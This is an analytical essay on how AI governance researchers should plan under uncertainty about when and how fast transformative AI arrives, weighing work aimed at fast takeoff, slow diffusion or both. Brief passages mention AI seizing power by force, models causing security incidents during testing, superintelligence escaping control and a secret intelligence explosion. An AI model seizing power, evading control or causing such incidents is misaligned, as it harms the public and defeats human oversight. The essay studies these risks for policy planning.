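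An agreement between the US and China to share power has an even stricter deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. The average share is the same, but the gamble carries an 80% chance of getting nothing. Both countries therefore have a reason to sign while neither knows who will win. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason, so a draft agreement finished a year late may be worthless.

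Some of this research would keep much more of its value than the rest if the guess were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to change the rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best AI models, which would be useful at any speed of takeoff. A power-sharing agreement drafted for 2028 would lose most of its value if takeoff began in 2045, when the balance of power might be entirely different, though the people who drafted it would still know how to draft and verify such agreements.

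MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not. They recommend preparing even though it may not happen, because much of the work costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to add safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability, and until then its only expense is designing and running the test. They compare waiting for certainty to waiting to buy home insurance until there is smoke in the kitchen.

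This is a good argument for drafting and training, but some of their other suggestions could do harm, unlike buying insurance. One is to speed up research on algorithms now, so that an intelligence explosion starts earlier but has less room for sudden improvement. If software was never going to improve explosively, this would leave institutions less time to prepare, for little gain. They also see a case for giving AI systems some legal rights, which might make AI less likely to seize power by force, but they acknowledge that some rights could make a takeover easier.

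### A bet on slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from nearly the opposite premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods, and they expect people to stay in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

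"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. It argues that companies give an AI system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly would not be given important work. The security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused during testing in 2026 weaken this argument, since a model can do damage before it has passed any test.

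*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI starts improving itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026) announced a non-profit to study such questions. The three still expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. METR's findings at Anthropic don't refute this, because AI research could speed up while hospitals and courts still adopt AI slowly.

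Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, partly because nobody can reliably list AI's risks before people use it. Resilience also helps whatever the source of the harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recall that people responded to early computer worms by improving software and repairing it faster, without restricting access to computers. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests, which works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

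The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail suddenly. If a government relied on it, a single leak or a cheaper training method could give dangerous abilities to people against whom nobody had prepared defences. With only a few suppliers, one flaw could also affect every product built on the same model.

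If they are right, research on resilience pays off for decades. One gap they point out is that we know very little about how attackers use AI. Legal research can also speed up useful adoption. For example, an American law confirmed in 2000 that electronic signatures were valid, which helped people trust online commerce.

Some of this work keeps its value if takeoff is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three kinds of resilience policy as "no regret": protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise and transparency, and setting up defences such as early-warning systems. Early-warning systems could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. But most of the other policies need legislatures, agencies and companies to act over several years, so they would have little effect if takeoff lasted only weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Washington has not acted even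 on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

A fourth kind, which includes promoting competition through open model releases, could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice works for a subsidy, which a government can withdraw, but not for an open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

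One critic's reaction suggests that the residual value is fairly high. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* rejects the premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because unusually dangerous AI makes it even more important not to slow defences. The agreement is only partial, because the critic also wants the West to keep control over AI's direction, which is hard to combine with open releases.

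### Two smaller bets

Forethought's January note recommends that people who expect long timelines build an AI safety field in China. The field would take many years to build, and China is more likely to be a leading developer by then. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, the project may have produced only a few contacts who could help in a crisis. It might also do some harm by training people who then strengthen China's AI companies.

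For short timelines, Forethought suggests detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. Those techniques would probably be obsolete by 2045, but Forethought expects the research community that wrote the plans to move on to other problems. People who wrongly prepare for early AI have years to reuse what they learned, while those who wrongly prepare for late AI may have no time to do so. This supports Greenblatt's view that work for early scenarios carries over better than work for later ones.

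### Rules written too early and windows missed

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which required makers of digital audio recorders to build in limits on copying. Winter and Bullock use it as an example of regulating too early. People soon began copying music on personal computers instead, so the law was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

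A mistaken law that still applies can do much more harm than an obsolete one. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept people dependent on dirtier energy, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. They also warn that mistaken rules are hard to remove, though the history of encryption is a partial counterexample. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

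Acting too late has different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would lose most of their bargaining power once AI could do their jobs. METR's findings suggest that this could happen soon at Anthropic, so a three-year study of how to organise such a union might finish too late for the union to be useful.

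Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government is more likely to overreact. If they are right, a missed window can also lead to bad regulation. People who mainly fear overregulation then have a reason to support early research too, as long as it produces knowledge and options and nobody turns it into binding rules too soon.

### When a named year passes quietly

A reasonable forecast can still damage its author's reputation. Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that once a named year arrives, most people feel entitled to complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He fears that by 2035 people may regard the whole idea of catastrophic AI risk as discredited, and that those working on it may have lost much of their influence.

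The newest forecasts make an uneventful 2027 less likely than it seemed when Ord wrote in March. But even Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI surpassing top human experts before 2028 at only roughly 50%. If that is the true chance, a perfectly calibrated forecast will still look wrong half the time to a policymaker who remembers only the year and disregards the long tail.

Revisions can also look like failures. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. They call such changes healthy, since good forecasters respond to evidence. Past failures also give sceptics reason for doubt. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 AI predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had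 failed.

Ord advises against statements that would discredit the field if AI came late. The drawback is that a range from next year to the next century gives a busy minister little reason to act, while a scenario with a date in its title reached a huge audience. Researchers could publish the scenario with the probability that it will not happen, though journalists may still leave the probability out.

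People who expect slow change can lose credibility too. If officials relaxed because a respected expert told them AI was a normal technology, and takeoff then was fast, they probably wouldn't consult that expert again. Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI keeps him from being plainly wrong, but it also means his view doesn't cover the case in which officials would need advice most urgently.

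### Measures that reverse sign

Some policies help if AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives later. Ord's example is the US controls on exports of advanced chips to China. They make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful AI now, but they also give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. By 2035 China would have had 13 years to develop that industry and might have moved ahead. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but focused on shorter timelines. He adds that by then China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips, which would make a Chinese lead in chipmaking even more valuable.

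Suppose the controls do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 6 units of harm if it arrives after 2035, ignoring the years between. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the controls are worth having when 10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 37.5%. Two analysts who agree on everything about the chip industry could still disagree about the controls because one puts *p* at 30% and the other at 50%.

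Evidence from 2026 does not show that the controls have already backfired. The November rule on remote access to chips would make little sense if Chinese companies could already get all the chips they needed at home. But the rule also gives them more reason to get their chips at home, which is the effect Ord worries about.

The benefits may be smaller than supporters hope. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan called the controls a modest intervention but argued that they do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Stopping that spread is a different goal from slowing China's AI companies, and the controls could achieve one without the other. For policies like this, a researcher should estimate the effect separately for each arrival date, since an average would hide the reversal. Repealing the controls in 2032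 would not undo the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

The people who choose a bet usually bear only part of its cost.

| Who pays | If AI arrives later or more slowly than assumed | If AI arrives sooner or faster than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Work goes out of date, and a confident forecast may hurt their reputation | Years of work may finish too late to be used |
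| The field | Funders and officials stop listening, even to people who never named a year | Too few people have the skills or drafts that governments suddenly need |
| The public | People pay for unnecessary rules and lose useful products | People face dangerous AI without adequate safeguards |

Researchers can have bad incentives when a wrong guess mostly harms other people. Someone who campaigns for strict rules may become well known while small companies pay to comply. Someone else may avoid warning that advanced AI could arrive early because they fear looking foolish, even though their silence would hurt the public far more than it would hurt them if the warning was needed. A funder can ask applicants to estimate separately how being wrong would harm the public and how it would harm their own careers.

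### Is under-preparation the worse mistake?

People often argue that governments should plan for early AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might respond chaotically. If it arrived in 2050, the apparent cost of preparing early would be some spending on testing, staff and monitoring, all of which would still be useful.

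Narayanan and Kapoor counter that money and people devoted to a speculative danger cannot help with present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and they may also block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A disaster is easier to see and to blame on somebody, but fear of blame evidently does not guarantee that governments will spend enough to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

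Much of the disagreement disappears when people say what kind of preparation they mean. Supporters of the claim that under-preparation is worse tend to have testing teams in mind, while critics are thinking of licences and bans. A testing team set up too early wastes some salaries, but an early ban can hold back a whole industry, so the claim may be true only for some measures. Sarma and colleagues themselves apply it narrowly, recommending that security measures assume the shorter plausible timelines because testing capacity built too soon costs comparatively little.

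As a general principle, the argument would justify too many precautions. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives early, *B* the net benefit of having prepared if it does, and *C* the net loss if it does not. Preparing is worthwhile if *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*. If *B* is 99 times as large as *C*, any *p* above 1% is enough. Since *B* may include the survival of humanity, an advocate can make it large enough to justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger.

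The same reasoning can justify the opposite policy. Suppose a strict licensing law loses 1 unit of value by slowing innovation. AI has a 5% chance of arriving early, and if it does, the law has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5, so the law looks worthwhile. But licensing might leave AI in the hands of a few companies. If that raised the chance of an equally disastrous seizure of power by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the law would be a mistake. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 points, so the calculation can support either policy.

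Winter and Bullock respond similarly to scholars who treat extinction as an infinite harm that outweighs any finite benefit. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so they doubt that its possible harms are any more infinite than its possible benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not settle the question by calculation, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis without a set of similar past events to count or a precise model to calculate from. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to bans and licences, but a much weaker one to hiring experts. Someone who expects catastrophe could answer that letting companies expose everyone to a serious risk also requires a justification that reasonable people would accept.

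A team can draft a strict emergency law without anyone having to pass it, which makes research less risky than the policies it studies. If takeoff is slow, the draft costs a few salaries and may teach the team something about the limits of existing powers. If takeoff is fast, legislators have a text that somebody has already checked for mistakes. But politicians might use the draft too soon or for another purpose, as happened with the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold. The team can reduce this risk by writing an expiry date and the conditions for using the law into the text.

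## Is work that suits every scenario less valuable than a well-chosen bet?

A team that fears guessing wrong can choose work that would help in every scenario, such as training civil servants to test AI systems. The obvious objection is that such work may be safe but mediocre. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would rather have an emergency plan, and someone who expects a slow one would rather have a study of how courts should handle AI. Since the work takes no position on timelines, everyone can support it. Plenty of other people may therefore already be doing it, and researchers may choose it to avoid offending anyone.

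Different people have made each part of this objection, mostly when writing about charity. Gregory Lewis, in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines an opera lover who claims that donating to the opera is the best way both to promote the arts and to improve human welfare. Lewis thinks listeners should suspect bias, because what is best for one purpose is "usually not the best for something else". One reason is that specialists make trade-offs. Elite runners and elite throwers, for example, are both fit but train differently. The other reason is chance. If the values of ten projects in a fast takeoff were unrelated to their values in a slow one, the same project would rank first in both only one time in ten, or one time in a hundred if there were a hundred projects.

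Lewis also sees a warning sign when people change their minds about something important and then find new reasons to carry on as before. A governance researcher should worry if their median date for transformative AI moved from 2045 to 2029 but their research plan stayed the same. Lewis admits that he has made such arguments himself, on behalf of charities that fight global poverty.

The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, warns that an idea with strong evidence, expert consensus and obvious appeal is "probably already well-funded". It also wrote that it would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does. A project with a 10% chance of doing 60 units of good has an expected value of 6 units, more than a project certain to do 5.

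That reasoning may not hold when the bets depend on the same scenario. If a funder backs 20 unrelated projects that each have a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But 20 projects that need a fast takeoff will all fail if takeoff is slow. To get the same protection, the funder has to bet on several scenarios.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off he faced as a co-author of that scenario. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones can be more useful even when any particular one is unlikely. Standards for robust policy can also be too easy to meet. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong, but a policy that does nothing would meet the "not harmful"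 part.

### What a community can achieve by splitting its effort

In the earlier example, a team had to choose one of three projects. F, the emergency plan, is worth 10 if takeoff is fast and 1 if it is slow. S, the study of courts and regulators, is worth 0 if takeoff is fast and 8 if it is slow. R, the training programme, is worth 5 either way. A whole community can instead divide its effort among all three.

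Suppose each payoff is what the project would achieve if the entire community worked on it, and that results grow with the square root of effort. Half the effort then achieves √0.5, or about 71%, of the full payoff. If half the community works on F and half on S, the total is 0.71 × (10 + 0) = 7.1 in a fast takeoff and 0.71 × (1 + 8) = 6.4 in a slow one. Both are better than the 5 achieved if everyone works on R. To beat the split in both scenarios, R's payoff would have to exceed about 7.1 in each.

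| How the community divides its effort | Payoff if takeoff is fast | Payoff if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on R | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Half on F, half on S | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Half on R, half on a second robust project that pays the same | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A third each on F, S and R | 8.7 | 8.1 |

This supports the objection, but less than it first seems, because most of the gain comes from dividing people among projects. A community that found a second robust project as good as R, and split its effort between that project and R, would match the two bets in a fast takeoff and beat them in a slow one. Adding R to the two bets is better still.

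Assuming a square root makes this result likely, because the first few people on any project are then extremely productive. If results grew in proportion to effort, the split between F and S would achieve 5 and 4.5, and R would be at least as good in both scenarios.

An individual researcher has to consider where others are working. With square-root returns, a project that already has four times as many people gains half as much from one more. If the two scenarios are equally likely, F has an expected payoff of 5.5 and R has 5, so the projects are nearly equal before crowding is considered. But if four times as many people work on R as on F, the next person does more than twice as much good by joining F. Coefficient Giving makes this point about crowding, and it would apply equally to F if everyone rushed to write emergency plans.

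### When the bets lose

Splitting the community between F and S looks worse if projects take a lot of effort to set up. An institute has to hire a director, obtain security clearances and win the trust of officials before it produces anything. Suppose setting up each project uses 40% of the community's effort. If everyone worked on R, 60% would be left, and they would achieve 5 × √0.6 = 3.9. If half worked on F and half on S, each project would have only 10% left, and the split would achieve 3.2 in a fast takeoff and 2.8 in a slow one. A small field should therefore run fewer projects than a large one, and it has more reason to choose a robust project.

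Poor coordination also hurts, but the split beats R in both scenarios as long as F gets between 25% and about 73% of the effort. If 90% of people end up on F, the payoff in a slow takeoff falls to 3.5. Nobody has counted how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline, so we don't know whether the real split is inside that range.

Bets can also undo each other. Suppose one camp expects a fast takeoff and campaigns to restrict powerful models to a few licensed companies, while the other expects a slow takeoff and promotes open releases. Each camp's successes would set the other back. If this conflict destroyed 30% of what each camp achieved, the split would do slightly worse than R in both scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would leave only those companies' own researchers with the deep access that safety research needs. Someone who fears superintelligence could reply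 that open releases would put dangerous models beyond anyone's control.

Both sides of a public quarrel may lose influence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that policymakers may come to see a divided research community as a set of interest groups. They cite nanotechnology, where a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. They think the researchers missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. This is only one case, and it's hard to know what a united field would have achieved.

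Robust work is most valuable when it makes the bets more productive. Suppose the community puts 20% of its effort into R and 40% into each of F and S. It achieves 8.6 in a fast takeoff and 7.9 in a slow one. If the trained officials also make the other two projects 25% more effective, because they can understand and use the results, the totals rise to 10.1 and 9.4.

Finding out which takeoff is coming can help even more. Suppose 20% of the effort went into monitoring that revealed this early enough for everyone else to switch to the right project. The remaining 80% would achieve 8.9 in a fast takeoff and 7.2 in a slow one, in both cases more than an even split between F and S would achieve. The gain disappears if the information comes too late for people to switch.

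### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas offer the fullest defence of work that suits several camps. When they wrote, AI policy researchers seemed divided between those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more advanced AI. They recommended an *incompletely theorized agreement*, an idea from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

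Stix and Maas give the example of norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse. Some researchers want such norms because they fear disinformation or crime, and others because they fear what openly published advanced AI might eventually do, but both groups can write the same rule. Stix and Maas also describe the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed closely on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

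A more recent case involves people who disagree about takeoff itself. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay in Asterisk, lists what Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* agree on. AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

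Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to improve itself rapidly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks to limit this. Both groups want independent audits of frontier models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

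Some of the forecasts published with these policies have already changed. In 2025 both groups thought AI that could match top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought AI better than top experts might well arrive before 2028. The case for audits and whistleblower protection still holds because it did not depend on the earlier forecast.

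Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where they will break down. The obvious weak point in this one is that the joint essay asks governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion but does not say what they should do if they find one. Some of its authors might then want to halt development, while others might want to publish the evidence and strengthen defences. Stix and Maas add that agreeing on a policy too early could cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy.

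Agreement of this kind is different from compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may get an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, a licensing law half as strict as one camp wanted might be too weak to stop an intelligence explosion and still burden small companies if AI turned out to be a normal technology. An independent audit is useful to both camps without being weakened. Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. They add that if people cannot achieve even the easy measures, there is little hope for the radical ones.

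Consensus also doesn't guarantee that somebody is already doing the work. Hardly anyone in Washington openly opposed the American testing centre, yet it stayed short of money. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because it depends on ordinary policymaking, which works badly in the federal government, and because politicians find it easier to justify acting against AI companies than changing society at large. Coefficient Giving's rule is a poor guide to public spending, though it may describe private donations well. Research that helps a popular measure pass or get funded can still be neglected.

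Lewis's objection is also weaker against a modest claim. He writes that what is best for one cause is unlikely to be best for another, but is "pretty likely" to be pretty good. By that reasoning, the claim that trained testers are useful in both kinds of takeoff is not suspicious, but the claim that they are the best option in both should be. He adds that one option is more likely to be best on two counts when there are few options to compare.

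### Does work for early AI carry over to later AI?

If work aimed at one scenario were nearly as useful in the others, researchers could bet on that scenario and still get much of the robustness of work designed for all of them. In his reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt says this is roughly true of work for short timelines. He expects such work to transfer well to longer timelines in most areas and to do little harm there. Work for long timelines, he says, transfers less well to short ones. He adds that people who focus on early AI should still think about how their work could backfire later.

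Suppose a year's work is worth 10 units in the scenario it is aimed at, and that work for early AI keeps half its value if AI comes late, while work for late AI keeps a tenth if AI comes early. If *p* is the chance of early AI, the first is worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and the second *p* + 10(1 − *p*). Work for early AI is better whenever *p* is above about 36%. If both kinds kept the same fraction of their value in the other scenario, *p* would have to be above 50%. So the difference in transfer favors work for early AI, but work for late AI is still better if early AI is unlikely enough.

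Some past projects support Greenblatt's view. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with selected partners, and seven years later Anthropic did something similar with a far more capable model. The AI Futures Project built its takeoff model to forecast rapid progress, and Gould and Bostock later used it to test waiting periods, which could matter across a range of timelines.

More specific work, such as OpenAI's attempts to detect AI-written text, has transferred worse. Even a small change of date can be hard to accommodate. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was finishing *AI 2027*, but Lifland has explained that changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Forethought points out that investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense on short timelines, since on longer ones their value may crash or rivals may overtake them. According to Ord, US chip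 export controls could help on short timelines but do harm on long ones.

Long-term work has a better record than Greenblatt's claim might suggest. Dafoe was building his field when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. By 2023 his work with Zaidi on nuclear history was relevant to a proposal then under discussion, and people from his centre held senior posts in government and AI companies. Ord was unsure whether there was enough time when he started *The Precipice*, but he says many people who now work on the largest risks tell him it inspired them.

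However, these projects had time to mature. A training programme that began in 2016 can supply experts for a crisis in 2028, but the same programme started in 2027 mostly can't. Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. The asymmetry Greenblatt describes therefore seems real for work that starts now, but it comes mainly from the deadline. Long-term work transfers much better to short timelines if it produces something usable in its first year.

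These examples are all well-known projects, so they are a biased sample. A better test would be to take every project that a funder supported in, say, 2023 in case timelines were short, and check in 2030 what people still used.

### Telling robust work from vague work

Stix and Maas think the worst result is an agreement on a principle so broad that it leads to no particular policy. People lose the chance to argue out their differences and get nothing practical in return. Their example is the principle that AI developers should ensure responsible development. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be concrete enough to act on.

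A researcher can check for this by naming, for each scenario, a decision that the work would change.

| Project | Decision it would change if takeoff is fast | Decision it would change if takeoff is slow | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that developers should act responsibly | None | None | Vague |
| Plan for the first month of an intelligence explosion | What a minister orders a company to do that week | None | Bet on fast takeoff |
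| Study of liability for medical AI | None | Who pays when an AI system misses a cancer | Bet on slow takeoff |
| Training for government testers | Whether officials ask a company to delay using a new model for its own research | Which AI systems a regulator allows in hospitals | Robust |

The answer should say who would make the decision, when, and what they would probably do without the research, not just that it "would inform policymakers." Compute reporting passes this test only if officials would act on the reports in both scenarios, by sending testers to a company after a sudden shift of chips into AI research and by raising an outdated threshold during slow progress.

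The researcher should then show each answer to someone who expects that scenario. A person who expects takeoff within a year may point out that the trainees would still be in training, and a person who expects decades of gradual change may know that hospital regulators already have good testers. If neither would spend their own time on the project, it is probably too weak in both scenarios, even if both would be glad for someone else to do it.

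Some good research would fail this test. In 2018 nobody could have named the proposal that would make Dafoe and Zaidi's history useful five years later, but a researcher could have named a type of decision it might inform, such as whether a new international agency should inspect AI projects or run them itself.

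## How should an agenda state the premises it depends on?

Researchers who bet on one scenario can say which one, but few say so clearly enough for anyone to check later whether the bet has failed. OpenAI never wrote down which view of takeoff its GPT-2 release policy depended on, and six years later the company and its former policy lead disagreed about it. Someone reading a list of research questions in 2027 needs to know whether its authors expected fully automated AI research by 2028 or by 2045, because that affects which questions are still worth a year's work.

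### How existing agendas do it

In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe describes three pictures of advanced AI and explains which work follows from each.

- **Superintelligence.** One or a few AI agents become vastly more capable than people. Dafoe finds this picture most useful for thinking about a fast takeoff. Researchers should help the groups most likely to build such a system do it safely, discourage races in which developers cut corners, and work out a "constitution" that settles who controls the system and how they share its benefits.
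- **An ecology of systems.** Many AI systems, some like agents and others like services or corporations, together outdo people at important tasks. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is one version. In another, Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, machine workers displace humans economically without any single moment of takeover.
- **A general-purpose technology.** AI resembles steam power or electricity. Even mundane AI could make repression cheaper, reduce workers' share of income, or weaken nuclear deterrence through better satellite and undersea surveillance. Such harms often have no single culprit, just as no one person is to blame for the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. Researchers therefore need expertise in many areas of policy and close links to existing institutions.

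A reader who favours one picture can see what to work on. But the superintelligence picture combines several premises about what AI will be like, how soon rapid self-improvement will begin and how fast it will go. If several rival companies automated AI research within months of each other and all their systems then improved rapidly, takeoff would be fast, as in the superintelligence picture, but there would be many systems, as in the second picture. Dafoe accepts that the pictures can overlap but does not weight them, so a funder who follows his advice to support a broad mix of work cannot tell how much to give each.

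Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, organise about 400 questions for MIRI under four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and to control AI development worldwide.
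- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** the US and China hold back each other's AI progress by threatening to sabotage it.

Barnett and Scher favour the first of the four scenarios and call the other three reckless. For 18 of the most important questions, they mark the scenarios in which an answer would help. Knowing the trends in how much compute frontier AI needs would help in all four, while knowing how a US project could gain a decisive advantage over other countries would help only in the national project and sabotage scenarios. A researcher who stops believing in either of those two scenarios can quickly see which questions to reconsider.

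Barnett and Scher's appendix lists the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, including that AI capable of catastrophe will probably arrive within years to decades, and that AI will then go from roughly human-level to superhuman in less than a decade. They acknowledge that their plans would change if such assumptions were badly wrong, but the appendix gives no probability for either and no observation that would count against them. "Years to decades" covers both 2027 and 2045, which call for different research. If superintelligence could arrive in 2027, somebody needs to write an emergency plan now. Barnett and Scher think a halt to AI development might have to last for decades, but questions about its second decade can wait. They do not sort their questions by date.

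Winter and Bullock number their assumptions: (1) there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years; (2) nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; (3) a technology so important to national security will need some government oversight; and (4) governments need years to build the capacity to govern it well. They don't defend the first assumption because they consider that beyond the scope of their essay. This is reasonable, since others have debated it at length and the essay's conclusion requires only that the possibility be real.

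The bigger problem is the timing of the first and last assumptions, because all four can be true and the strategy can still fail if AI arrives before governments are ready. The premise about when AI arrives should therefore give an earliest date as well as a latest one.

Winter and Bullock's list may also be missing an assumption. An undated web preview of their essay lists five, including that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The April 2026 text does not list that one, though they do rely in it on a rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm. Someone who rejects that rule may want strict regulation now, so it belongs on the list.

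Many policy proposals leave out their premises about timing. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a CSET study, looks for the assumptions behind five American proposals from OpenAI, three civil society groups, a group of academics, the California legislature and four US senators. (The lead author is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology".) All five proposals assume that developers, users and governments will share information. Four assume that the government has enough skilled staff for technical tasks such as setting standards, and four assume that independent auditors are available to examine AI systems. The proposals agree much less about which technical safeguards work.

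The CSET researchers asked why, what, who and how each proposal would govern. They left out "when" because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should happen. They also couldn't tell whether the authors thought their assumptions were already true or expected them to become true later. This matters for auditors, since earlier research had found that many lacked independence and clear standards. A proposal that relies on auditors will work only if the profession matures before the dangerous models arrive, which is a premise about timelines even if nobody has labelled it as one.

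California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, defined covered models using a $100 million training-cost threshold that DeepSeek's cheap training run soon made obsolete. The bill required a state agency to start updating the definition in 2027, on the unstated assumption that the original would work until then. If the legislators had written that assumption down, somebody might have asked what would happen if training costs fell sooner.

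### Assumption-based planning

Military planners have a method for finding premises like this. RAND researchers developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended and the old trends stopped being a good guide. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book with the same title, illustrates them with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

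1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The dinner depends on the guest being free on Friday.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail during the life of the plan. A spouse will probably be free for a birthday dinner, but someone invited on a first date may not be.
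3. **Attach a signpost to each.** A forecast of rain on Friday morning is a warning that the patio may be unusable.
4. **Plan shaping actions.** These make an assumption more likely to hold. The host can book a table and have an unreliable car repaired.
5. **Plan hedging actions.** These prepare for an assumption to fail. The host can ask a neighbour on Thursday whether the neighbour's car would be available.

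The host has to ask the neighbour before anything goes wrong. *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning* (Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hedging from contingency actions, which people take only after events depart from the plan.

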